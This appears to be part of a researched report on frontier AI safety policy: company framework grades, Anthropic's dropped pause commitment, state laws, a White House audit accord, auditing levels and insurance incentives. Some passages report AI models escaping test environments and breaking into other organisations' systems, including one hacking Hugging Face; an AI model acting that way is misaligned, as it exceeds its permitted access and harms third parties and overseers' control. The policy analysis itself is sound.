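Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its grade went from D to D+. It had run more internal and external tests, and its new framework covered loss of control and explained in more detail how the company looks for threats. The reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. If the new leaders caused the improvement, a safety practice spread because different people took charge, even though the practice was no easier to adopt.

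xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and from a D to an F. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model. They also counted reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. On paper, xAI had already retreated. Its February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

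Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need. That is a fair point about filters, which customers can install, but it doesn't explain Mistral's lack of a framework. Only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. DeepSeek, which also publishes weights, now has a risk policy.

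The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios notes. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators. Their concerns may partly explain why every company received harsh grades, but are less likely to explain why Meta and xAI moved in opposite directions.

### How the leaders weakened their promises to pause

A company may find that a model has reached a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic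 harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its other reasons are the difficulty of proving that a model has crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and doubt that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

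This argument is strongest for safeguards that need a government's help, and weaker as a case against pausing, which needs no new technology. Anthropic also reports that it introduced its 2025 weapons safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, so competition had not yet made caution too expensive.

An appendix on competitors sets out what remains of the commitment to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
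|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their efforts, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to use | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

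The last row is unusual because it commits a leader to adopting its competitors' safety methods. But no row requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the race models in earlier sections describe. One laggard is enough to cancel the promise in the second row. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all five would qualify is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

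One way for a model to meet the demanding definition of "highly capable" is to help double the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the pace. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The promises in the table may therefore already matter, and whether they require a delay depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its competitors. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

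The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update the policy has had.

Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. An Anthropic employee replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic did write in the 2025 version that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in such a case, but the employee accepts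 that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Competitors who thought so have now learned otherwise, which makes the next promise of this kind less useful for building trust.

Other leaders had made similar changes, some of them earlier. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Until April 2026, Meta's framework required it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the requirement might not apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

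The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends flexible thresholds by arguing that fixed ones could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But the companies are measuring themselves against one another, so if one lowers its safeguards, the extra risk from the next company's model looks smaller, and that company can lower its own safeguards without breaking its framework. Stelling and colleagues think companies may need a way to coordinate to prevent this.

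### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal requirement. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules for testing AI systems, quotes the legislature's finding that frameworks were already an "industry best practice" but that not all developers reported enough. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice.

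| | Whom it reaches | What it requires | Penalty or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier AI developers | A public framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, covering internal use of models too | Fines of up to $1 million for each breach of the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A public framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
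| EU Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk that choose to sign | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with measurable limits on acceptable risk | An accepted way to comply with the AI Act |

Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the laws cover much smaller disasters. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework that uses the laws' thresholds.

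Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The law is partly a way to collect evidence for later legislation. They list basic questions the state still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

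The level of detail matters because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments. A company that commits to outside testing before every release breaches its framework if it skips a test, but one that says it "may" invite testers can hardly breach its framework, so its chance of a penalty, q, is close to zero. The fine is also small, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Unless regulators insist on specific commitments, companies could benefit from the vague language that SaferAI marked down.

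### What changed at the laggards

So far there is little sign that the laws have changed the laggards' behavior. The Future of Life Institute links the new and updated frameworks at five companies, including Meta and xAI, to approaching American and European deadlines. Meta published its stronger framework three months after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have prompted it, but Meta's change of leadership could also explain it. xAI last updated its framework more than four months before the law took effect and had not replaced it by June.

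Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no public framework five months after SB 53 took effect. Some may be too small for the American laws to cover, or outside their practical reach. A developer can also satisfy the European code by giving its framework to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that it has not published. DeepSeek's December policy refers to a framework published by two Chinese organisations, which suggests that Chinese guidance influenced it more than California's law did.

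The laws may do more to stop companies from abandoning their frameworks than to improve the frameworks. A large developer can still weaken its promises, as Anthropic did a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, but in California it can no longer legally go without a framework. This minimum is low and leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The White House has given frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

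## Audits and common standards for AI developers

The 31 December deadline comes from a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. An outside auditor can check whether a company does what its safety framework promises, and a common standard lets auditors check its competitors in the same way. Neither affects a company that doesn't take part, unless a law, a customer or a supplier gives it a reason to join. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Illinois has the first American state law to require yearly audits of large frontier AI developers, but the requirement does not begin until 2028.

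### What six companies agreed at the White House

News reports give the accord two titles, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the text in detail. Each company promised to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
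2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. No Chinese or European developer signed.

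The promise about hacking followed several accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the accord could change more there than at Anthropic or OpenAI, if xAI keeps to it.

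### The dates and the missing details

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Trump administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
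| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

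The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor or set a deadline for fully implementing the controls. The reported terms also do not specify how much an auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result. A company could therefore meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December to examine one narrow question and keeping the answer private.

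Like the AI accord, the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking had no penalties, but outsiders could count the cars that had the feature. Under the accord, they will probably be able to count only the auditors hired, which is a much weaker measure of safety.

The task force could still fill some of these gaps. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards and leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law.

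### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The essay prompted talks among leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

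FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. Expulsion can therefore end a firm's business, which makes F, the size of the penalty in the adoption condition, very large.

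Without a similar law, an AI standards body could not compel developers to join. A developer that expected to fail the tests could stay out, and a member that disliked the results could leave. Antitrust law might also limit how far members could punish a competitor, as it did in the chemical industry.

A gatekeeper could take the place of a law, as browser makers do for certificate issuers. In AI, the closest equivalents are the companies that sell chips and rent out computing power. Nvidia has signed the accord and supplies many developers, but it has not promised to turn away customers that refuse audits, and turning them away would cost it sales. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest sellers of cloud computing, have not signed. None of these companies could stop someone from using an open-weight model on a computer they already own.

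Elon Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models before release. A competitor has a good reason to look hard for faults, unlike an auditor who hopes for repeat business. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and each company would have to let its rivals examine unreleased products. Musk's plan would at least include three or four leading Chinese developers, though it gives them no obvious reason to agree.

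### Standards that already exist

A new body would not have to start from nothing. Four sets of organisations already produce guidance, tests or standards.

| Organisation | What it produces | Who uses it | What makes a company use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance on safety frameworks and testing | Its member companies | Membership is voluntary |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests of models' abilities and safeguards | US agencies, and developers that agree to tests | Developers cooperate voluntarily |
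| International standards bodies ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Companies that want a certificate | Customers may ask for one |
| European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Companies that the Act covers, once the standards are ready | An easier way to show compliance with the law |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. Faisal reports that the White House task force will now use the Forum to communicate with the accord's signatories. That would give the Forum a larger role, though it cannot fine or license anyone.

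CAISI is more independent of the companies, and it can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. It needs the company's cooperation to test a closed model before its release. Although it can publish a bad result, it cannot block a release.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can check that it does. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in 2024, and Anthropic did in 2025. Companies outside the White House accord can also submit some of their practices to inspection this way.

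However, ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. A certified developer could assess a serious risk, record it properly and release the model anyway. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42001 may help a disorganised company more than one that is reluctant to adopt safety techniques.

European harmonised standards would have more legal force. When a company follows one that the EU has approved, regulators presume that the company meets the parts of the law the standard covers. The European Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The standards mainly cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the EU's code of practice in the meantime, so the delay affects them less than it affects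 companies building products with their models.

### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check companies' claims and practices using "deep, secure access to non-public information". This would cover a company's security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally, as well as its public products. They propose four levels of assurance:

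- AAL-1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. They recommend it as the next goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take much less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

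The White House accord does not specify any of these levels. Anthropic and OpenAI announced more specific arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic described its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI; other organisations have less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
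| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives one organisation unusually broad access, while OpenAI has brought in four with more defined tasks. A single team that sees the whole company can more easily notice a problem nobody asked it to look for. Four teams bring different skills, and a company would find it harder to influence all of them. Both companies chose their own evaluators, which leaves some risk that they favour agreeable ones. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies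 and auditors.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why access matters. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the published report could hardly have discovered this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

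Even a well-informed auditor cannot make a company act on a finding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix failures, and a way to report them to the people affected. The accord calls for companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but only a committee of each company's own board checks that they do.

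A board committee could still help when managers overrule their safety staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An internal team that can take such concerns directly to independent directors has a better chance of delaying a release, although the directors may not accept the lost revenue.

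### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to have independent audits every year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois requires these audits in addition to company documents and reports, which are the main focus of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code.

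A developer that meets the law's definition must be audited even if it refuses to sign an accord, so the law adds an expected penalty (qF) for companies that voluntary schemes miss. It will probably have less influence over a foreign developer that publishes model weights and has no office or paying customers in Illinois.

The year before the first audits also gives auditors time to prepare. Demand could otherwise outgrow the supply of qualified auditors, and companies might settle for a checklist. Brundage and colleagues propose a system for accrediting auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

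Federal politics could still change the outcome. Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws before, as Duball notes, and Trump opposes new federal rules. But OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier AI developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI already has such evaluators, so the bill would add little to its costs while requiring competitors that have none to bring them in.

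### How insurers and business customers could help

Insurance can give a developer a financial reason to accept an audit. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million, and an insurer will charge at least that. If an audit shows that the chance is 1%, the expected loss falls to $5 million. An audit costing $2 million would pay for itself if the insurer passed on most of the saving.

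A careless developer might refuse an audit because it could show that the developer's risk is 4%. The insurer can respond by charging every unaudited company the rate for a high-risk one. Safer companies then have a reason to prove their safety, and companies that still refuse look worse.

Insurance can push AI developers to accept audits only if insurers decide whether they cover harm from AI. If a general business policy covers it without mentioning it, the developer has protection and no reason to accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. They also want public bodies to buy only from frontier AI developers with explicit cover, and to include auditing in their purchasing requirements, especially in health and defence. The threat of losing government contracts could put substantial pressure on Microsoft or Amazon,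 but much less on a company that does not sell to governments.

There is little evidence that insurers or customers have led a reluctant developer to accept audits. The auditing paper sets out what they could do, though some of its authors could gain from the proposal because they work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or insure AI risks. Legal risk seems to be growing. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But both companies already allow outside evaluations, and neither lawsuits nor insurance has visibly changed the companies that do not.

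Business customers have often rewarded low prices rather than safety. Low prices have helped Chinese open-weight models win American users, even though published tests showed that the models' safeguards were weak. Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters, because a company has little reason to insure against losses far greater than it could ever pay.

Car insurers set a more encouraging precedent by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose ratings and awards gave carmakers a reason to improve automatic braking beyond what they had pledged. AI insurers could likewise pay for published tests of many developers' models, and they would not need a developer's permission to test models whose weights have been released.

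### The charge that leaders write rules to suit themselves

The companies calling for common standards are also the most likely to help write them. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage, and suggests that safety law could become a convenient way to control the market.

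Rules can favour large companies even when they apply equally to everyone. A $5 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. A standard could also require a method that only some companies can use. A requirement to monitor every conversation, for example, would rule out open-weight models, however carefully their developers had trained them.

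Critics have some grounds to be suspicious of the accord, because its signatories drafted it and will meet to write the standards that follow. So far, though, Microsoft and Amazon have stayed out without a penalty, and small developers and other non-signatories have no obligations under it. Critics would have stronger grounds if a later law simply adopted what the six companies had agreed among themselves.

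A warning can be true even if the motive behind it is selfish. Government testers in the United States and Britain, who sell no AI models, found weak safeguards in several Chinese models in their own tests. CAISI, the US tester, has political reasons to emphasise these results, but anyone can download the models and repeat the tests.

Self-interest can help a safety method spread. A leader that already pays the safety tax gains when a law makes its competitors pay it too, so it may support a rule it would otherwise have fought. But it may ask the law to require its own method instead of whatever prevents the harm. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by exempting small companies and having people outside the industry approve the tests. Brundage and colleagues want the government to have the final say over auditing standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does over FINRA's rules.

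### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Another objection is that even well-meant rules can backfire if they are weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a general-purpose developer that first decides how much to invest in a model's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then makes its own improvements and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.

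In a made-up example that ignores performance, each point of safety adds $20 million to revenue, which two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company x² million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds five points, because the fifth costs it $9 million and earns it $10 million, while a sixth would cost $11 million.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
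|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75m | $75m |
| 8 for the finished product | 0 | 8 | 8 | $80m | $16m |
| 6 for the developer's model and 12 for the finished product | 6 | 6 | 12 | $84m | $84m |

With a minimum of 8 for the finished product, the developer adds nothing and earns $5 million more, because it knows the specialist must by law make up any shortfall. The specialist pays for all eight points but has no reason to add a ninth, so the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule. Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway.

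Their reply to the objection is in the last row. A higher minimum that covers both companies raises safety and leaves both better off. Neither would have chosen this alone, since each had a reason to leave the extra work to the other. The rule assures the developer that the specialist will also do its share.

The White House accord and Illinois's audits apply to AI developers, and in this theoretical model a rule that covers only the developer does not backfire. State rules on chatbots and automated decisions may carry more risk of backfiring because they can apply to companies that build products with someone else's AI model. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting demanding requirements for those products and regulating the developers as well.

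Nobody has tested the theory on real AI companies, and it leaves out much of what makes laggards hard to influence. It assumes that there is only one developer, that safety raises revenue, and that companies face strict penalties for breaking the rules. It also assumes that a specialist can add whatever safety the developer left out. A hospital software company, for example, can test a model's medical advice, but it would struggle to remove the model's knowledge of how to make a weapon.
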